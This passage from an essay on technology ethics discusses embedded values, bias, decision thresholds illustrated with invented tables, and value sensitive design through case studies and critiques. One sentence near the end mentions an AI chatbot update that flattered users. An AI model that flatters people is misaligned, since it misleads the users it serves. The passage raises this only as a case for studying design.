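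A defender of the design condition could say that the machine fails to embody equal access but doesn't embody its opposite. They could add that once the makers learn that it regularly disadvantages some voters, they have a duty to redesign it. This reply preserves the moral criticism without implying that every side effect is a value.

But the condition favours designers. Few people set out to build something unfair, so very little software would embody unfairness by this definition, while a company that aimed at fairness and partly achieved it could say that its product embodied fairness. The condition also requires evidence of motives. An airline that listed single-carrier connections first could say that travellers liked them, and an outsider would need internal documents to show that the airline wanted to push rivals down the screen.

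Brey's definition relies on observable effects, but someone still has to decide which uses are central. A hospital might use a forecast of patients' spending both to plan its budget and to choose patients for extra care. The forecast may lead to unfair treatment only in the second use. If both uses are common, the harm doesn't occur in all the central uses, so on a strict reading the program has no embedded disvalue.

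### When only the users change

Friedman and Nissenbaum avoid some of these difficulties by treating bias as a property of a system in use. Brey repeats an example of what they call emergent bias, in which a bank installs a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighbourhood where most people can't read. The same machine may have worked well for years outside an office. Its hardware and code are unchanged, but most of the people around it now can't use it.

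Brey thinks that Friedman and Nissenbaum's three sources of bias can be extended to values in general, so that an embedded value might also be emergent. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that people can study embedded values largely or wholly independently of a system's actual use. An engineer examining the cash machine in a laboratory could see that it required reading, but not that its next users would be unable to read. It seems clearer to say that the machine has a built-in reading requirement, which creates a bias when the machine is used in a neighbourhood where people cannot read.

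### How sure is sure enough?

A different argument concerns the many programs that have to make decisions from uncertain evidence. Their designers have to choose how much evidence is enough, however good their intentions and however well they know their users.

The argument began in the philosophy of science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Rudner conceded that pointing to scientists' choice of research topics proves little, since one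 can say that this choice comes before the science.

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson sets aside biased data and commercial pressure and asks whether even a superhuman engineer could build a machine learning program without making value judgements. In one of her examples, software that detects people with 70 percent accuracy would be inconvenient but acceptable for switching on office lights, and intolerable for stopping a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians.

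Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims, and a program estimates the probability that each is fraudulent. It gives 800 claims a probability of 2 percent, 100 claims 20 percent, 60 claims 50 percent and 40 claims 90 percent. The estimates are accurate, so 102 claims are fraudulent. The office suspends payment on every claim above some threshold. In the last two columns of the table, the less serious kind of error counts as 1 point.

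| Suspend claims from (invented) | Honest claims suspended | Fraudulent claims paid | Total errors | Cost if a wrongful suspension is 4 times as bad | Cost if a missed fraud is 5 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 114 | 16 | 130 | 472 | 194 |
| 50% | 34 | 36 | 70 | 172 | 214 |
| 90% | 4 | 66 | 70 | 82 | 334 |

Thresholds of 50 and 90 percent both produce 70 errors, so the program is 93 percent accurate either way and the office can't use accuracy to choose between them. But at 50 percent, 30 more honest people go without money than at 90 percent, and 30 fewer frauds get through.

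The general rule follows from comparing the expected costs. Let H be the cost of suspending an honest claim, M the cost of paying a fraudulent one, and p the probability of fraud. Suspending the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)H and paying it has an expected cost of pM, so the office should suspend when

p > H / (H + M).

The threshold is 80 percent if a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed fraud, and about 17 percent if a missed fraud is five times as bad as a wrongful suspension. A designer who aims for the fewest errors has treated the two as equally bad, which is also a value judgement.

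### Reporting the probability instead

The natural reply is that the designers don't have to choose a threshold. They can report that a claim has a 50 percent chance of being fraudulent and let the benefits office, which answers to the public, decide what to do.

Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists can avoid value judgements by reporting only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and could be wrong about that too. His critics answer that assigning a probability isn't accepting anything, because it only reflects how strongly the evidence supports a claim. The critics seem right that reporting a probability of 50 percent requires less of a value judgement than suspending someone's payments. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's argument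 was flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, arguing that they have to make value judgements for deep-seated practical reasons.

Johnson accepts that a value-free method of updating probabilities might be possible, but thinks that machine learning restricted to it would be implausibly limited. A self-driving car can't give its passengers a probability and wait for them to weigh the possible errors. Even where a person makes the decision, the designers may have to put the results into a form that a busy official can use. If they show risky claims in red, someone has to decide how risky a claim must be to appear in red.

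Johnson's main example is COMPAS, a program that judges across the United States use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker's guide describes the program's assessment as the first of five steps and leaves the interpretation and the decision to the people handling the case. A judge might use the same score to set bail or to direct help towards someone at risk, and mistakes would do different harm in each case. So the maker has a good argument that weighing those harms isn't its job. But Johnson cites research showing that such scores influence judges' rulings, often increasing disparities in sentencing.

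Accurate probabilities can also lead to unequal errors. As Johnson recounts, ProPublica found in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. An invented example shows how this can happen even if a score means the same thing for everyone. In two groups of 100 defendants, each person is given either a 60 or a 20 percent risk of reoffending, and both figures are accurate in both groups. In the first group, 50 people get the higher score, and in the second, 20 do. If everyone with the higher score is labelled a future criminal, 20 of the 60 people who don't reoffend in the first group are wrongly labelled, compared with 8 of 72 in the second.

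| If judges treat 60% as high risk (invented) | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who would not reoffend, but have a high score | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| People who would reoffend, but have a low score | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, no score can be equally accurate for both groups and also give them the same rate of each kind of error. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters most. A designer who reports only probabilities leaves that decision to the judge, who may not realise there is one to make. The real figures are also uncertain because ProPublica counted new arrests, a proxy for new crimes.

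Johnson also argues that apparently technical preferences, such as a preference for simple models, can carry social values. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. About twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should. This example is less persuasive than the argument about thresholds, because the single dose was a mistake even if accuracy is all that matters. Better trials could have corrected the dose, but the benefits office could not learn from any amount of data how many missed frauds are as bad as one wrongful suspension.

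### Effects, values and blame

Critics of a program often show that it has unequal effects, then say that it expresses certain values, and finally blame its designers, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

An investigator can measure software's unequal effects without knowing anything about its designers. These measurements don't show that the effects are unfair, since a lender who refuses people with unpaid bills also treats applicants unequally, and that may be fair.

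Whether the design expresses a value depends partly on what "express" means. Brey separates what an artefact tends to bring about from what it symbolises. The characters in a computer game may reveal racial prejudice whether or not playing it makes anyone more prejudiced. The voting machine, by contrast, made voting harder for short people but symbolised nothing about them. Brey adds that embedded values need not reflect the designers' own.

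Blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done. Brey points out that saying a computer system embodies values doesn't imply that the system deserves praise or blame, and Miller says that rejecting the idea that technology is neutral doesn't relieve technologists of their responsibilities. Someone can deserve blame even when their actions have no effect. If a programmer tried to penalise a rival airline's flights but a typing error set the penalty to zero, the programmer would still have tried to cheat, even though the rival lost nothing.

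Designers who never thought about short voters may have been careless, but they are much less to blame than designers who keep the same display after a test shows the problem. The Home Office is also harder to excuse, because campaigners had told officials about Dutch married women's names while the digital immigration system was still being designed. Pitt could agree with all this, since he thinks values and responsibility belong to people.

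People can also have good reason to change a program before deciding who is to blame. New York's regulators, for example, objected to the health-risk score's results whether or not anyone had intended them.

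## Value sensitive design: methods, results and criticism

If a designer had asked early on how tall the voters would be, they might have noticed that some would struggle to read the voting machine's text. Value sensitive design is an attempt to make such questions a routine part of building technology. Batya Friedman, who co-wrote "Bias in Computer Systems", began developing it with the psychologist Peter Kahn. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) traces the method's three parts to a 1992 paper by Friedman and Kahn about human agency and responsible system design. The name first appeared in the mid-1990s. In 1999 the two joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up a laboratory for the method.

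In their 2006 overview, *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". This definition includes everyday preferences like morning tea, but the method concentrates on values with moral weight, such as privacy and fairness. They take a middle position on whether software can embody values. A shared calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail makes it easy to hold staff to account and hard to keep anything private, but its effects also depend on how people use it.

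### Three kinds of investigation

In a conceptual investigation, the design team works out whom a system will affect, which of their values are at stake and what those values mean. The definitions determine what the team will look for later. A team that defines trust as confidence in a system's reliability will count crashes. Friedman and colleagues define trust as a relationship between people, in which you believe others would not harm you even though they could. An online shop that never crashes could still fail by that definition if customers suspected the owner of selling their addresses.

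An empirical investigation studies people, through interviews, surveys, experiments or records of what they do. A technical investigation studies the technology. For example, some office video systems blur colleagues' view of each other, and others show it clearly. Examining how much each system reveals is technical work, and asking workers how they feel about it is empirical work. Technical work can also mean building something new. The researcher Fuchs built a notification service for office teams in which one person's wish for privacy overrides the others' wish to know what that person is doing.

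A team can begin with a conceptual, empirical or technical investigation and should return to earlier ones as it learns more. A study of web browsers shows how testing the software can change the team's initial definition.

### Informed consent as a browser feature

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a user's browser, often to recognise the user later. In 2000, according to the Federal Trade Commission, 59 percent of websites that collected identifying information did so without telling users or asking for their consent. In a poll the same year, 88 percent of users wanted sites to ask for consent.

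Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and others derived five conditions for informed consent online from the rules that protect people who take part in medical and other research. Users must get accurate information about the likely benefits and harms (disclosure), understand it (comprehension), be free from coercion (voluntariness), be capable of deciding (competence), and have a clear chance to accept or refuse, and to withdraw later (agreement).

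The team then used these conditions to assess how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed between 1995 and 1999. Both browsers had improved, but they still accepted every cookie by default without notifying the user. Users who looked for details could see a cookie's contents but not its possible harms or benefits. In Internet Explorer, users could refuse third-party cookies (those from companies other than the one running the site) only one at a time.

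Next, the team modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. A sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red and the rest in green. Clicking on an entry opened a tool for managing that cookie. Early versions supported consent but made the browser less usable. Testing led the team to add a sixth condition, minimal distraction. If a browser prompts users about every trivial cookie, they may become too numb to notice an important one, or may start to accept or refuse everything automatically.

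The redesign also uses a proxy, because its colours show who set a cookie rather than how much harm it could do. A user who relies on them might ignore a green cookie that deserves attention.

### Finding the people who never touch the system

Direct stakeholders use a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders are everyone else it affects. Designers of computerised medical records, for example, have often considered doctors, nurses and insurers but paid too little attention to patients, who may never use the software but whose privacy it puts at risk.

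When Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues studied offices without windows, they came across a less obvious group, people who were filmed without knowing it. The study compared people working beside a real view of a plaza, a live video of the same view on a large screen, and a covered window. In early results, people looked at the screen as often as at the real window, but long looks at the real window helped them recover more from mild stress. The people walking through the plaza did not know they were on screen, so the team surveyed 750 of them and interviewed another 30 in depth. More women than men worried about their privacy, and this was true whether the video went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would see it.

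Almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder, so Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people whom a system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. They also treat stakeholder groups as roles, since one person can hold several. A planner who uses software to choose a bus route, for example, may also live on that route. But a team has to guess how strongly a system will affect people before the system exists, and it is most likely to underestimate the difficulties of the groups it knows least about.

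To find value tensions, the team lists the benefits and harms for each group, then identifies the value behind each. For example, the office screen may improve a worker's mood and creativity but reduce a passer-by's privacy.

Interviews can show that a value conflict is narrower than it looks. Suppose a family wants to put a camera in an elderly relative's home, and the relative objects. When an interviewer asks why, the relative says the family can know that visitors come, but not who they are. Asked why again, the relative says that a new friend is none of the family's business. A sensor that reported visits without identifying the visitors might satisfy both sides. Friedman and colleagues therefore recommend treating most value conflicts as constraints on the design instead of choosing one value and abandoning the other.

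Designers using a later technique, value dams and flows, look for features that many people welcome and features that even a few strongly oppose. The rationale for taking a small minority seriously is that its opposition can stop people from adopting the technology. This practical rationale protects some minorities better than others. Office workers can refuse to use a calendar, but people who need a welfare payment can't refuse the benefits office's software, so their opposition is easier to ignore.

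### UrbanSim and the argument over a city's future

UrbanSim was a much larger test of the method. Paul Waddell, Borning and their colleagues built it to predict how a metropolitan area would develop over twenty years or more under different policies, such as building a railway or freeway, or limiting urban growth. The program simulates the decisions of households, businesses and property developers, and tracks the effects on land use, traffic and the environment. By the time of the 2006 overview, the team had applied it to the regions around Honolulu, Salt Lake City, Houston, and Eugene and Springfield in Oregon.

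People in these regions wanted incompatible things. Some cared most about open space, walkable neighbourhoods or affordable housing, while others wanted room for businesses to expand, easy movement of freight, short commutes or protection for property rights. Some wanted as little government intervention as possible. If a team had built its own idea of a good city into the simulation, it would have taken sides in the dispute that the simulation was meant to inform.

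The designers therefore separated the values they would deliberately support from those of the stakeholders. They committed themselves to three:

- Fairness, so that the simulation would not favour any group, policy or means of transport.
- Accountability, so that people could check whether it reflected their concerns and judge how far to trust it.
- Democracy, so that people could state their own values and compare policies in light of them.

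They treated everything else, from open space to property rights, as a stakeholder value that the simulation should neither favour nor rule out.

To put this into practice, the team used indicators, measurable results such as the acres of rural land built on each year, the degree to which poor households live apart from others, or the split between car and public transport journeys. The team drew these from research on how people think about the environment, from indicator projects run by local communities, and from the policy literature. A website grouped the indicators under economic, environmental and social headings, and users picked the ones that mattered to them.

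| After twenty years (invented) | With a new railway | With a new freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Rural land built on each year | 900 acres | 1,600 acres |
| Journeys by public transport | 12% | 6% |
| Average commute | 31 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Land available for new businesses | 2,100 acres | 3,400 acres |

Even if they accept the same forecast, a conservation group that picks the first two indicators will prefer the railway, and a chamber of commerce that picks the last two will prefer the freeway. Facebook's engineers had to decide how many likes a comment was worth, but the UrbanSim team let the people in the debate decide how much each indicator mattered.

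Giving everyone an indicator required changes to the program. A simulation meant only for car traffic can divide a city into fairly large areas, but these are too large to show journeys on foot. Without that detail, people who wanted walkable neighbourhoods would have had no indicator. The team therefore needed a finer scale, and in Oregon it used squares of 150 by 150 metres. It also stored the results in a database separate from the models, so that someone could add an indicator later without rewriting the simulation.

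To be accountable, the team published the source code, its list of known bugs and its plans. Tests ran whenever somebody changed the program, and if one failed, a real traffic light in the laboratory and a copy on the website turned red. The team also started the model with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield, ran it to 1994 and compared the forecast with what had happened. Predicted and actual job density had a correlation of 0.917, measured over each square and its neighbours.

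That figure sounds impressive but is hard to interpret, because most jobs stay roughly where they are. Consider five invented districts.

| District (invented) | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| B | 400 | 300 |
| C | 300 | 400 |
| D | 200 | 150 |
| E | 100 | 150 |

A forecast of no change gets every district wrong, yet its correlation with the 1994 figures is about 0.98. Planners want to know what a new freeway will change, so a stricter test would compare the predicted changes with the actual ones.

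The separation between the team's values and everyone else's also has limits. A resident who thinks the government should not plan land use at all may see a planning tool as biased however many indicators it has. People who will move to the region in fifteen years cannot pick indicators. Somebody still decides which indicators to include and how to calculate them. The measure of poverty segregation, for instance, depends on where the poverty line is drawn. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that UrbanSim cannot ensure democratic decisions by itself, but they don't regard it as neutral about democracy either.

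### Which values should count?

The method has no ethical theory for ranking the values it identifies. Manders-Huits raised this objection in 2011, and others have repeated it since, according to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026), a review of the method's use for AI. Manders-Huits also warned that designers who rely on surveys might confuse what people value with what they ought to value. If nine out of ten people crossing the plaza said they didn't mind the camera, the researchers would have learned what most people thought, but not whether it was acceptable to film the tenth.

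*Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* adds that the method can't justify the trade-offs designers make. In the office screen study, for example, the researchers knew from the experiment, survey and interviews who would gain and who would lose, but the method gave them no way to decide whether the workers' well-being outweighed the privacy of passers-by.

Friedman and Hendry deliberately left the choice of moral theory open because moral philosophers disagree. Designers can add the theory that suits their project. Van Wynsberghe used care ethics, which stresses relationships and the needs of dependent people, to design robots for healthcare. Capability Sensitive Design adds a theory that judges arrangements by what people are actually able to do and be. *Being Concerned with Substances of Concern*, an article about dilemmas in designing products for reuse and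 recycling, gives another reply, that the method guides designers' thinking and was never a formula for producing solutions.

Cociancig and Heuer examined 37 studies of AI systems and found only two that took their values from an explicit ethical theory. The only practical effect they saw was that the theory replaced the method's usual list of values with a different, ranked list. They seem unimpressed, but critics say the method lacks such a ranking. People could still challenge the ranking. The designers of the UK liver scheme could have consulted every group of patients and adopted a theory, and a younger patient could still have objected that it was the wrong theory.

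Designers can most easily defend leaving the question open when someone with proper authority will answer it. For example, elected officials decide whether to build the freeway, and voters can remove them. But when a company installs a camera above a plaza, the people it films have no vote, and the designers' trade-off may be final.

### Universal values and missing voices

Friedman and colleagues hold that some values are universal, although people express them differently. Inuit families living in an igloo have no separate rooms, for example, but they have conventions that give them some privacy. Friedman and colleagues present this claim of universality as a finding of psychology and anthropology. In their overview, they also list values that designers often need to consider, including welfare, property, privacy, freedom from bias, autonomy and environmental sustainability, and they describe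 the list as incomplete.

In a 2012 article, Borning and Michael Muller argued that the method claimed too much. They wanted it to take a more modest position on universal values and to use lists of values suited to particular settings. They also wanted published studies to include more of the participants' own words and to make clear who the researchers were and what they thought. The criticism carries some weight because Borning had helped to create the method.

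After studying older people in Australia, Burmeister and colleagues proposed adding freedom to the list of values. Le Dantec and colleagues argued that any list, even with a disclaimer, gives the values on it a higher standing than those left off.

Friedman and Hendry partly conceded the point in 2019, saying that the method has no definitive answer on whether values are universal. That removes the overclaim, but designers still have to decide where to start. A short list of values can help a team notice something none of its members would have mentioned, but it can also let researchers decide in advance what participants care about. In the 37 AI studies, most of the listed values came more often from the literature or the researchers' own outlook than from the people they consulted, although autonomy and trust came about equally from both.

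Including a value on the list doesn't ensure that researchers address it. The list includes universal usability, which means making everyone a successful user of technology, including the short voter at the voting machine and the customer who can't read the cash machine's instructions. Autonomy appeared in 17 of the 37 studies and privacy in 15, but universal usability appeared in none. Some studies may have dealt with it under another name, but its absence is odd in a field that grew out of research on bias.

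Cociancig and Heuer suggest that researchers should count themselves as stakeholders and publish their own values before they begin. This would help readers to judge a study, but it would not give participants more influence. In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that most projects had not dealt directly with power and had assumed that the researchers' practices, the organisation's policies or the law would support doing the right thing. In the case of Dutch married women's names, the Home Office already knew what better stakeholder analysis would have shown.

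### How many projects build anything?

In a 2023 review of the method subtitled "What happened to the technical investigations?", Gerdes and Frandsen found that researchers often neglected these investigations. In an earlier review, Winkler and Spiekermann examined 17 projects that covered all three kinds of investigation, and only four explicitly reported revisiting any of these investigations. When projects included technical work, researchers relied mostly on their own expertise and seldom on stakeholders.

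Cociancig and Heuer did not find the same neglect in AI research. Of their 37 studies, 34 included conceptual work and 21 covered all three kinds of investigation. But they had excluded 155 of their 474 search results because the researchers had carried out none of the investigations, so the sample consists of work by people who took the method fairly seriously.

The figure of 21 also depends on what counts as technical. Many of these investigations consisted of translating values into design requirements, usually without explaining how. Bozdag and van de Poel, who did this for news recommenders, wrote that "usually more than one translation is possible". A requirement that a recommender support autonomy could lead one programmer to add an off switch and another to add an explanation beside each story. Finding out which gives readers more control would require building and testing both.

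Only one of the 37 studies reported repeating an investigation, although several others refined a prototype after getting feedback. A single pass can miss problems. Without testing, the team in the cookie study would have ended up with five sensible conditions but a browser that people found too distracting. Not every project needs to produce software, and researchers who use the method to diagnose a problem can reasonably stop earlier, provided they don't present their recommendations as a design that works.

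### What evidence shows that it changes outcomes?

When value sensitive design was new, many people said that designers could not deal with values explicitly in technical work. According to the workshop report by Friedman and colleagues, the early projects set out to prove them wrong, using an account of the process and the finished product as evidence. The report cites the cookie study, which showed that a definition of informed consent could expose faults in existing browsers and guide the design of a new one. The study did not compare the result with what an equally skilled team would have built without the method.

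The UrbanSim evidence has a similar gap. The Oregon test measured the accuracy of the forecasts, not whether residents had a fairer debate or officials made decisions that more people could accept. The plaza study offers firmer evidence of a smaller effect. Because the researchers looked for indirect stakeholders, they surveyed people in the plaza and asked them some of the same questions as the people in the office. Women in the two groups gave similar answers, but men in the plaza were more concerned about the display of people's images than men who had watched the screen. The method kept the researchers from understating men's concern, as a survey of the office group alone would have done, but it had not yet changed what anyone installed.

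In the workshop report's discussion of evaluation, Friedman and Pieter Vermaas suggest several ways to assess the method as a whole. Researchers could show that it works across many fields, that stakeholders find its results more acceptable than those of ordinary design, or that it succeeds where ordinary design has failed. They could also convince particular audiences that it works, but this would show that the method is persuasive, not that it is effective. Acceptability is a better measure, though people may accept a design because they don't know what it does to them, as patients did with the health-risk score.

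A fairer test would give the same task to twenty teams and train a random half of them in the method. Judges who didn't know which teams were trained could then try out the products with people from every affected group, including groups the brief didn't mention. Random assignment matters because designers who choose the method probably care about values already, so their products might be better even without it. The trial would be expensive, and student teams might not behave like a company with a deadline.

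Failed projects would be easier to collect and almost as useful. The workshop report notes that collections of case studies in design research typically include only successes. It recommends recording failures too, and asking in each case whether the cause was the method, an unskilled designer or a badly framed task.

### Uses in AI

Cociancig and Heuer published their review in February 2026, but the studies in it date from 2024 or earlier. The studies cover clinical decision support, self-driving vehicles, drones, voice assistants, recommenders and military systems. Only one mentions generative AI, the kind behind today's chatbots. Cociancig and Heuer found that people used the method in much the same way whatever the system, although a drone and a recommender can fail in very different ways.

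The review outlines two new projects, a self-driving vehicle and a psychotherapy chatbot. For the vehicle, designers would start from a theory of meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to human moral reasons and that its outcomes be traceable to responsible people. They would look for further values in public debate, then draw mock-ups of features such as a driver override and revise them with stakeholders. For the chatbot, they would interview users, hold focus groups with therapists about features such as data storage and emotional responsiveness, and compare a prototype with an existing product. Outside the review, *Personalised care, youth mental health, and digital technology* applies the method to a similar field.

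These outlines are plans, so they can't show that the method improves an AI system. The chatbot plan has one advantage over the trial that failed to stop OpenAI's flattering update. A therapist in a focus group would have reason to object to flattery that users enjoyed, though whether the objection led to a change would depend on who made the final decision.

### Proxies that drift after release

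Design methods concentrate on the period before release, but a proxy can stop tracking its goal afterwards, as the users, their behaviour or their values change. In *Design for value change*, Van de Poel (2018) noted that researchers had paid little attention to how values change while people are using a system. He classified these changes and proposed technical features that would help a system cope with them by making it adaptable, flexible or robust.

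UrbanSim had some of this flexibility, since its team could add an indicator without rebuilding the models. But someone has to keep checking whether the existing indicators still fit, and the method has no fixed schedule for this. Empirical investigations can take place after people have used a technology. *Evaluating value mediation in patients with chronic low-back pain using virtual reality*, for example, examined how the technology affected patients' values. With AI, one such study may soon be out of date. According to the workshop report, a software update can change a system's behaviour quickly, and systems based on machine learning may be unpredictable by design.

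Suppose a company uses the number of weekly conversations as a proxy for how much its therapy chatbot helps. At release, researchers interview frequent users and find that 70 percent are coping better than before. Over the next year the number of conversations rises steadily, but that share falls to 55 percent because more of the frequent users are lonely people who talk to the chatbot instead of their friends.

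| Frequent users interviewed each time (invented) | Coping better at release | Coping better a year later | How often chance alone would produce a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 22 | About one time in five |
| 200 | 140 | 110 | Less than one time in 300 |

With only 40 interviews, the company could dismiss the fall as chance. Cociancig and Heuer found that small samples were a common complaint in the studies they reviewed, because interviews take so much time and money. A team that can barely manage one round before release will probably not repeat it every year on a larger scale.

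Value sensitive design can still help the company prepare for drift. The conceptual work should define "helps" without referring to the number of conversations, and stakeholder analysis might identify the friends and relatives who would notice a change first. The company would have to decide before release how often to repeat the interviews, how large a fall would require action and who could switch the feature off. Otherwise, the people responsible for increasing the number of conversations may also decide whether that number is still a good measure of help.
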